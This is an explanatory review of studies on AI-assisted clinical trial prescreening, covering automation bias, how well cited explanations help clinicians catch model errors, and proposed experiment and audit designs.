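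The time saving is more convincing. Doctors took about 35 seconds per pair with TrialGPT and 61 without it, a reduction of 42.6%. Both doctors were faster with the tool, and the average saving was at least 32% for every trial and at least 35% for every patient. However, timing started only after the doctor had become familiar with the patient's note, so the times mostly cover reading and applying the criteria, whereas with a full hospital record most of the work is finding the facts.

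The doctors' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, including the first author. Unlike a newly trained coordinator, the doctors presumably knew how TrialGPT worked and where it tended to fail. Jin and colleagues describe the study as a pilot of limited size.

The TrialGPT article also cites the time saving as an example of how useful explanations are. The experiment doesn't support this, because nobody screened patients with TrialGPT's labels alone. A doctor who trusted the labels could have saved just as much time without reading any explanation. The article also doesn't report how many of TrialGPT's predictions for these 36 pairs were wrong, so the doctors may have had no errors to correct.

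### What the Penn and Emory coordinators saw

The Penn and Emory trial used real records from community cancer practices and a much larger sample. It ran from August 2023 to July 2024 and included 355 patients with colorectal cancer or non-small cell lung cancer, according to the website Syfrah, which reproduces the trial's registry entry. The company Mendel.ai supplied the AI software and funded the study.

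Coordinators extracted facts commonly needed to judge trial eligibility, such as cancer type and stage. Two or three clinicians, who didn't know which group a response came from, set the correct answers. A response counted as accurate only if it matched theirs exactly, and the main outcome was the average share of correct facts per chart. This measures the step before an eligibility decision, and a coordinator can record a laboratory value correctly but still misapply the criterion.

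According to MedPath's copy of the registry entry, *Assessing the Performance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Augmented Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data*, the assisted coordinators received "a list of elements abstracted by the AI algorithm" and a ranking of the patients most likely to qualify. The entry doesn't mention source passages or written reasons.

Mendel.ai's chief executive, Karim Galil, described the interface more fully in a 2024 interview with Beaney for Clinical Trials Arena. He said it displays the patient's record and directs the nurse to the evidence, so the nurse can judge whether it is relevant. His example of an error was the abbreviation "ER", which can mean oestrogen receptor or emergency room. If a tool reports a positive oestrogen receptor result and cites "seen in ER", a nurse will notice the mistake at once.

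The coordinators could probably open the source passages, but the evidence for this is a general description from the company that sells the software. The trial compared the list, the ranking and any links to the record, all together, with no AI help, so it can't show how much each contributed. The software may also differ from the LLM systems in other studies, since Galil contrasted it with LLMs and the researchers called it natural language processing, a broader term, in their conference abstract.

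### More accurate but no faster

The researchers expected AI to make review faster without reducing accuracy, and an early analysis suggested they were right. Its abstract, *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, describes two coordinators who checked blocks of 20 charts for 13 criteria, with or without the software's annotations. The analysis used a 5% margin, so assisted coordinators could be slightly less accurate and still count as "noninferior".

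The final results were different. Parikh, the study's lead author, gives the main figures in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* adds that AI alone was less accurate than people.

| Result | Interim analysis (74 patients) | Final analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, coordinators with AI | 78.7% | 76% |
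| Accuracy, coordinators alone | 76.7% | 71% |
| Accuracy, AI alone | 63.5% | Below coordinators alone |
| Time per chart with AI | 34.1 minutes | About 37 minutes |
| Time per chart without AI | 43.9 minutes | About 37 minutes |

The early time saving of almost ten minutes later disappeared, so the 2024 figures are not good evidence that the software speeds up chart review. The accuracy gain, meanwhile, grew from two points to five.

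The five-point gain is modest but useful. If the final analysis also covered 13 facts per chart, assisted coordinators got about two more facts right for every three charts. Winship Cancer Institute quotes Parikh's estimate that this could let a busy cancer center screen 10 to 20 more patients a week. The trial didn't test that estimate, because it used old, de-identified charts and nobody approached a patient.

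Parikh suggests that coordinators spent less time finding information and more time checking the AI's work, which may have kept them from relying on it too much. That is plausible, but the totals would look the same if coordinators had simply become faster at manual review with practice. A log of the pages they opened could distinguish between these explanations.

The difference from TrialGPT's user study probably comes more from the records than from the software. Jin and colleagues' doctors had already read a short description before timing began, whereas Galil says cancer records run to hundreds of pages. Similarly, coordinators in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a vendor's study, completed simulated tasks at least 40% faster with AI, but the tasks involved extracting information from trial protocols, not patient records. A protocol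 is a single document, so the reader doesn't have to reconcile years of notes by different doctors.

### Where the AI helped and where it hurt

The AI's effect differed greatly between criteria. AI raised coordinators' accuracy on biomarkers, such as tumor mutations, from 81% to 91%. Winship Cancer Institute also reports a benefit for cancer staging. On ECOG performance status, a scale of how well a patient copes with daily life, coordinators did worse with the AI than without it.

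Neither account explains the difference, but it may be partly due to how doctors record these facts. A biomarker result usually appears in a laboratory report, and once the software has found the report, a coordinator can confirm the result at a glance. Performance status can change from visit to visit, and some notes describe what the patient can do without giving a score. The software can cite a real score that is out of date, and a coordinator who doesn't look further will copy it. If so, a source passage would help with biomarkers but do little for performance status.

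The drop in accuracy on performance status is the clearest sign in these experiments that a model can cause new errors. Unless the drop was due to chance, the software must have led coordinators to more wrong answers on that criterion than it helped them fix. Parikh gives no figures for the drop, but reports more generally that staff did worse with the AI in areas where it was badly wrong, which he attributes to automation bias. In other areas the AI was right but staff doubted it, so staff and AI together were less accurate than the AI alone.

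The interim figures for overall accuracy reveal little about error correction. The AI alone got 36.5% of the facts wrong, coordinators working alone got 23.3% wrong, and assisted coordinators got 21.3% wrong. If these figures all cover the same charts, assisted coordinators must have corrected at least 42% of the AI's errors to bring the total down to 21.3%. By the same reasoning, coordinators working alone must have been right on at least 36% of the facts that the AI got wrong. Both true rates could be much higher, so we can't tell from these totals whether seeing the AI's answer made coordinators more or less likely to get those facts right.

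The exact-match rule complicates this further, because if the software recorded the right fact in the wrong form, a coordinator could "correct" it without noticing any clinical mistake.

The table sets these results beside those of Fang and colleagues, whose clinicians judged referred patients with and without TrialGPT 2.0.

| Study | Overall accuracy | Correction of the model's errors | New errors caused by the model |
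|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT user study | 97.2% with the tool, 91.7% without | Not reported | Not reported |
| Penn and Emory trial | 76% with the tool, 71% without | No rate in Parikh's summary | Lower accuracy on performance status |
| Fang and colleagues | 94.0% with the tool, 94.2% without | At least seven of eight strong recommendations of unsuitable trials | Four suitable trials dismissed with the tool, two without |

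Fang and colleagues come closest to measuring error correction, although their reference labels depended partly on the judgements being tested. The randomised trial of RECTIFIER doesn't fit in the table because its main results, according to HealthDay, were rates of eligibility determination and enrolment.

Two features of the Penn and Emory trial limit how widely its results apply. It included only patients with at least five documents in Mendel's database, which left out the thinnest records. Winship Cancer Institute notes that patients from underrepresented groups often have fragmented or poorly standardised records, and that prescreening errors affect them more. The software also dates from 2023 or 2024. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but coordinators who see fewer mistakes may check less carefully.

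A later study at Penn uses Mendel's platform with 300 prostate cancer patients. According to BiotechHunter's *Leveraging EA8191 to Assess AI-Augmented EHR Abstraction*, the platform ranks patients by the number of eligibility criteria they meet, and staff then review the criteria and flag eligible patients. If the platform wrongly marks a criterion as not met, the patient moves down the queue, and staff who run out of time may never see the passage that would have revealed the error.

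### Experiments that change what the reviewer sees

Studies of X-ray reading have come closer to isolating the effect of an explanation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which 106 radiologists and 117 other physicians received diagnostic advice with or without an explanation, given as an annotation on the image. Physicians were more accurate with the explanation.

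An annotation on an X-ray is reasonably similar to a cited passage because both direct the reader to the evidence. But an annotation can raise average accuracy just by making good advice more persuasive, so testing whether it also helps physicians notice bad advice requires separate results for cases where the advice was wrong. An X-ray is also easier to check than a medical record, because the physician can see the whole image at once, while a record may contain 200 other notes the physician hasn't read.

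In a wrist X-ray study registered with ISRCTN, a registry of clinical research, participants first make a diagnosis without AI. They then see either a suggested diagnosis or a short structured report that adds information such as the AI's confidence and feedback on image quality, and they can revise their answer. This order lets researchers count every change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In prescreening, staff usually see the AI's answer first, and they may be easier to mislead than somebody who has already committed to a diagnosis.

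Neither version of the AI output in that study corresponds to a quotation from a record. The protocol in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) may be a closer match for the text-reading part of the job. It compares people who use an LLM to help extract data from research with people who do so without one, and a secondary outcome is their ability to identify and correct errors. Because it tests the tool as a whole, it can measure whether people catch an LLM's errors but not whether a citation helps them do it.

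### A design that would isolate citations

The same experiment in trial screening would need three versions of the AI's output. Suppose the model wrongly answers "met" in the creatinine example, where the latest result is above the limit.

| Version | What the coordinator sees |
|---|---|
| Label alone | "Met" |
| Label and reason | "Met. Creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL, which is below the limit." |
| Label and cited reason | The same text, with the quoted passage, its date and a link to the record |

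Comparing the first two versions measures the effect of the reason, and comparing the last two measures the effect of the citation. Without the middle version, any benefit could come from either the reason or the citation. A fourth group should work with no AI output, because errors caused by the AI output can only be measured against people working without it.

All three assisted groups have to see the same labels. In "Show Your Work", asking for a quote changed some of the models' answers, so running a different prompt for each group would mix the effect of different labels with the effect of the information shown alongside them. It would be better to generate the full output once and hide parts of it. Every group should also be able to open the complete record, as coordinators can at work, while the software logs which pages participants read.

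An experiment could make citations look like a strong safeguard or look harmful, depending on which errors it includes. If the model cites the laboratory report of 2 February, the date on the quotation reveals the mistake, and coordinators who see the citation should do best. If it cites the clinic note of 12 March, which has the old value pasted in, the citation makes a wrong answer look well supported, and coordinators who see only the label may do better.

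Researchers should include errors of several kinds in these experiments, such as invented quotes, outdated values, misapplied limits, passages that a later entry overturns, and wrong answers about conditions the record never mentions. They should report the share of each kind that screeners correct. Real model mistakes are preferable to planted ones because they come with the reasons the model actually gave. Planted errors can fill gaps, since a good model may make too few errors of a given kind.

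Clinicians who have not seen the AI's output should set the correct answers. This avoids the problem in Callies and colleagues' study, where an error that a user accepted counted as a correct answer. The results also need to include decisions the model got right, because a group that rejected everything would catch every error but be useless in practice.

The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose coordinators correct 50% of errors when they see a label and reason, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 65% when a citation is added. They would need about 170 wrong answers in each condition. If one answer in ten is wrong, that means 1,700 decisions per condition, or about 131 charts with 13 criteria each. All four conditions could use the same charts, with a different coordinator reviewing a given chart in each condition. At 37 minutes per chart, the total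 is about 320 hours, or 16 hours for each of 20 coordinators.

This is a minimum, because some coordinators are more careful than others and some charts are harder, so the decisions aren't fully independent. Separate results for each kind of error would also require more charts. The number of decisions needed depends even more on the share of wrong answers. If only 3% were wrong, which may be more realistic for a current model, each group would need more than 5,600 decisions. Researchers could add errors to keep the study small, but coordinators who keep finding mistakes are likely to become more suspicious than they would be at work, and the experiment would then overstate how many errors they normally catch.

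## When a cited explanation misleads the reviewer

A genuine quotation can still lead a reviewer to the wrong decision, as the creatinine value pasted into the clinic note of 12 March did. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in trial screening or how reviewers respond to it. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on diagnosis, medical exam questions and general knowledge. In most of those experiments, participants could read the whole case, whereas a coordinator has usually read only a fraction of the record.

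### How a genuine quotation misleads

The examples in the table are invented. In each one, the quoted words appear in the patient's record exactly as shown.

| Problem | Criterion | Quotation | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | No brain metastases | "Brain MRI: no metastases" | The scan is eight months old, and a newer one found a metastasis |
| Partial | Not taking blood thinners | "Warfarin stopped" | The sentence continues "for Thursday's biopsy, restart on Monday" |
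| About a relative | BRCA1 mutation | "BRCA1 mutation confirmed" | The heading above it reads "Family history: sister" |
| Copied forward | No chemotherapy in the past 28 days | "Currently on cycle 2 of chemotherapy" | A doctor pasted this sentence from March into a June note, and treatment ended in April |
| Correct but irrelevant | Ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out per beat) of at least 50% | "Heart sounds normal, no murmur" | A stethoscope can't measure ejection fraction |

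The chemotherapy quotation would wrongly exclude a patient, and the other four could wrongly admit one.

A better display would fix some of these problems. If the screen shows the whole sentence and the heading above it, the reviewer will see that the warfarin is due to restart and that the mutation is the sister's. A date next to the MRI result would show how old it is, but not what the newer scan found. The chemotherapy sentence is harder to fix because its note is from June. Pasted text usually matches the original word for word, so a program could find the earliest note containing the sentence and show that date as well. This wouldn't work if the doctor had reworded the sentence.

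No display setting helps with the heart sounds quotation, which is complete, current and about the right organ. The reviewer has to notice that it doesn't answer the question.

### Checking the passage instead of the patient

When a model marks a criterion "met" without citing evidence, a coordinator who doubts the verdict has to search the record and may find a contrary entry along the way. With a citation, the obvious check is whether the passage matches the model's description of it. This takes seconds, and the passage usually does match. But the coordinator has then checked only one passage, while the decision depends on the whole record.

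Whether this does more harm than good depends on what reviewers would otherwise have done. The share of the model's errors that they catch is roughly

share caught = v + (1 − v) × r × f,

where v is the share of errors that are visible in the passage shown, r is how often reviewers go on to search the rest of the record, and f is how often such a search finds the problem. The formula assumes that they notice every visible error. Suppose v is 40%, r is 10% and f is 70%. Reviewers then catch 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.7, or 44%. Reviewers who see only a label and search the record every time would catch 70%. If they searched less than about 63% of the time, though, they would do worse than the group with citations. Busy staff might well accept most bare labels without looking, in which case even a citation that narrows their search is an improvement.

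*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people look at a source. The 303 participants, recruited online, asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some answers had no citation and others had one or five. Participants could see a source's web address by moving the mouse over its number, and they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Even this figure overstates how often they verified an answer, because seeing the address doesn't show whether the source supports it. Clinicians responsible for a patient would presumably check more often.

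In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The effect of partly relevant citations is harder to judge, because the irrelevant citations were links picked at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with these random links less than answers with relevant ones. According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the only reported direct comparison with uncited answers covers answers whose links people had checked. Average trust was 7.55 with random links and 7.73 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that irrelevant citations raise trust.

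### Automation bias in doctors

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong it can be in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

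During prescreening, coordinators also come to trust the model before they encounter its errors. If a model is 97% accurate, a coordinator sees an average of about 32 correct answers before each wrong one. The drop in accuracy on performance status among the Penn and Emory coordinators may be an example of the same bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of how wrong advice from an LLM affects doctors' diagnoses. In the trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with the option of consulting advice from ChatGPT. Half received sound advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted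 difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read it may have been larger.

However, the trial had no group without AI. The first group had correct advice on those three cases, so some of the gap must reflect the help they received. The trial shows that even trained doctors do much worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, but not how much wrong advice lowered their performance compared with having no AI.

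Evidence from live care is more reassuring, though narrower. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some specialists had a chatbot's assessment of the patient. In the trial, a classifier could barely tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, which suggests that they weren't copying its content. The comparison covers all consultations together, so it doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

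### Explanations for wrong advice

If explanations protect people from bad advice, the effect should be clearest when the explanation is obviously poor. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test of this by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from short case descriptions with chest X-rays. Each participant saw three cases with a standard AI model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half, chosen at random, also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model was using.

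| AI model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Some of the explanations for the biased models openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, yet with explanations clinicians recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy. The 95% interval ranges from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible, but the explanations didn't come close to undoing the harm.

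Doctors can't tell from highlighted areas of an X-ray why those areas matter, so written reasons might work better. In the radiology experiment with the chain-of-thought prompt mentioned earlier, 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* concludes that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

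The figures for wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. With the plain output, they followed 30.6% when the brief explanation was also wrong and 25.0% when it was correct. The reasoning looks protective only when compared with the ranked list, where radiologists followed 80.0% of the wrong diagnoses that had a wrong explanation. The improvement more likely came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned first (80% of cases against 75%) and from radiologists being somewhat more willing to accept its correct answers.

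Experience seems to matter more than the wording of an explanation. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Among laypeople, explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but medical students deferred to its bad advice more than the physicians did. Research coordinators vary widely in clinical training, so some may lack the knowledge that let the physicians resist bad advice.

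### A citation that seems to support the wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether reviewers can tell a relevant citation from a conclusive one. The researchers built CORA, which answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question without CORA, then saw its answer and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted. After rating whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, they could change their own.

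Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The table shows what the doctors did when only they or only CORA had the right answer.

| Doctor's view of the citations | Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
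| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When doctors believed a citation supported CORA's advice, they changed their answers almost as often for wrong advice as for right advice. When they saw no support, they rejected nearly all the wrong advice but also two-thirds of the right advice.

Going along with a citation that looked supportive was still reasonable on average. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the top row, where the doctors gained 93 correct answers and lost 15. This makes the problem hard to train away. The habit usually helps, but it leaves doctors exposed to the occasional wrong answer with a source that looks supportive, and higher average accuracy hides those errors.

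This result needs some caution because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor who was unsure of an answer may have been more inclined both to rate a citation generously and to switch, even if the citation had no effect. The right-hand column also covers only 48 decisions. Because every doctor saw citations, we can't tell from this study whether they would have made fewer mistakes without them.

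In one respect, errors could be harder to catch with patient records than with dermatology questions. No guideline passage can truly support a wrong exam answer, so a careful enough reader could have found the mismatch in all 23 cases. The pasted creatinine value does support the wrong conclusion, so checking the conclusion against it would not reveal the error.

### Where explanations and sources reduced over-reliance

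Some experiments had better results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI model that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw an LLM-written explanation scored 72.5%. The group with explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. That was the highest correction rate of any form of help tested, but it still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

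In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The experiment varied whether the chatbot was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it gave links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

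*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that LLM explanations increased reliance on AI predictions without making people more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable, but since accuracy did not improve, the extra time was not a sign of better checking.

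The difference probably lies in how easily people could check what they read. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the question's text. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the links opened full web pages, where a reader could find facts that the chatbot had left out. An explanation that only sounds convincing gives the reader neither way to check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

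A quotation is enough to check some eligibility criteria but not others. When GPT-4o misjudged a breathing test result, a reviewer could reject the answer using only the quotation and the criterion, much as a reader can check an LSAT answer against the question's text. A cited explanation should help in such cases. For "no recent worsening of heart disease", however, the relevant facts could be in any of 200 notes, so a cited explanation may falsely reassure the reviewer. The link to the full record may then be more useful than the quotation, if staff have time to follow it.

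### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

One proposed remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has given their own. Xu and colleagues' results support this. Columbia University reports that people in their study who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more, and that explanations shown first produced particularly strong deference, even among physicians.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no advantage in having clinicians write their own analysis first. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see a GPT-4 system's analysis of a case either before or after writing their own. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who wrote their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The three-point difference could be due to chance.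 The AI-first group also scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. GPT-4 alone scored 87% in this trial, so clinicians who deferred to it usually benefited. Answering first could protect clinicians only when the AI was wrong, and Everett and colleagues don't report those cases separately. The dermatology experiment does, and every doctor in it answered first. They still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support CORA. Answering first may make doctors less likely to follow bad advice, but it evidently doesn't always prevent it.

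Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician's answer can influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A screening system should therefore finalize its answer before it receives the reviewer's. Otherwise, its agreement will be little evidence that the reviewer is right.

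Time is the bigger obstacle in prescreening. A coordinator who judges every criterion unaided has already done the whole manual review, so the AI saves no time. It makes more sense to ask for an independent judgement only on criteria where a wrong answer could endanger the patient or where the evidence is likely to be scattered.

### Showing contrary evidence and doubtful assumptions

A system could search for passages that count against its answer and show them next to the supporting quotation. If that quotation was outdated or copied forward, the reviewer would see the newer scan or the end of the chemotherapy on the same screen. Two findings suggest that reviewers would respond to visible conflict. People relied less on explanations that contradicted themselves, and users of TrialGPT 2.0, which listed reasons for and against each trial, strongly recommended fewer unsuitable trials than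 clinicians working alone.

Neither result isolates the effect of showing contrary evidence. Everett and colleagues' system also listed conflicting evidence for each diagnosis, but all the clinicians who used the AI had access to that list. The feature also adds a risk, because if the search misses the newer scan, the words "no contrary evidence found" will make a wrong answer look even safer. The screen should state which notes and dates the search covered.

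Flagging doubt has more direct support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial by the researchers who ran the Pakistani one. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which again contained deliberate errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged scores from three LLMs of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

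That is a useful gain from a simple addition to the screen, but a hospital may see a smaller one. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the three rating models were not particularly likely to share them. The rating models might share ChatGPT's real mistakes, as any model that checks another might, and would then give a wrong answer a green light. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could account for the gain.

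A traffic light signals general doubt, whereas an eligibility system can often show the exact assumption it made, such as "Assumes no organ transplant, because the notes don't mention one". A coordinator can settle that with one question to the patient. VERDICT records such assumptions, but its evaluation measured which rationales a clinician preferred, not whether the list of assumptions helped anyone catch an error. Many exclusion criteria are assumed not to apply because the notes don't mention them, and staff who see 12 such warnings for every patient will probably stop reading them. It would help to show only the assumptions that would change the decision if they were false.

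### Auditing confident decisions

All these remedies depend on a reviewer examining the case. They don't help when a system decides alone, and they help little when staff approve a decision at a glance because the citation looks good. In the earlier 1,000-decision calculation, three-quarters of the errors had rationales that would not have made a reviewer suspicious. To find errors like these, a hospital has to recheck some decisions that look fine.

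None of the experiments above tested such an audit, but simple statistics show what one could achieve. If a share p of confident decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. So if auditors check 150 decisions and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 2%. Checking that many takes 50 hours at 20 minutes per patient, the time Rosenthal and colleagues give for manual screening. A large program can do this once or twice a year, though perhaps not for every trial.

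The auditors should work from the full record without seeing the AI's answer or its citation. They should also sample rejected patients separately, especially in workflows like the RECTIFIER trial's, where staff don't review them. An audit can't correct decisions about patients outside the sample, but it can show what kind of error is going uncorrected. If most of the errors come from pasted text, the hospital should start by showing reviewers when each sentence first appeared in the record.
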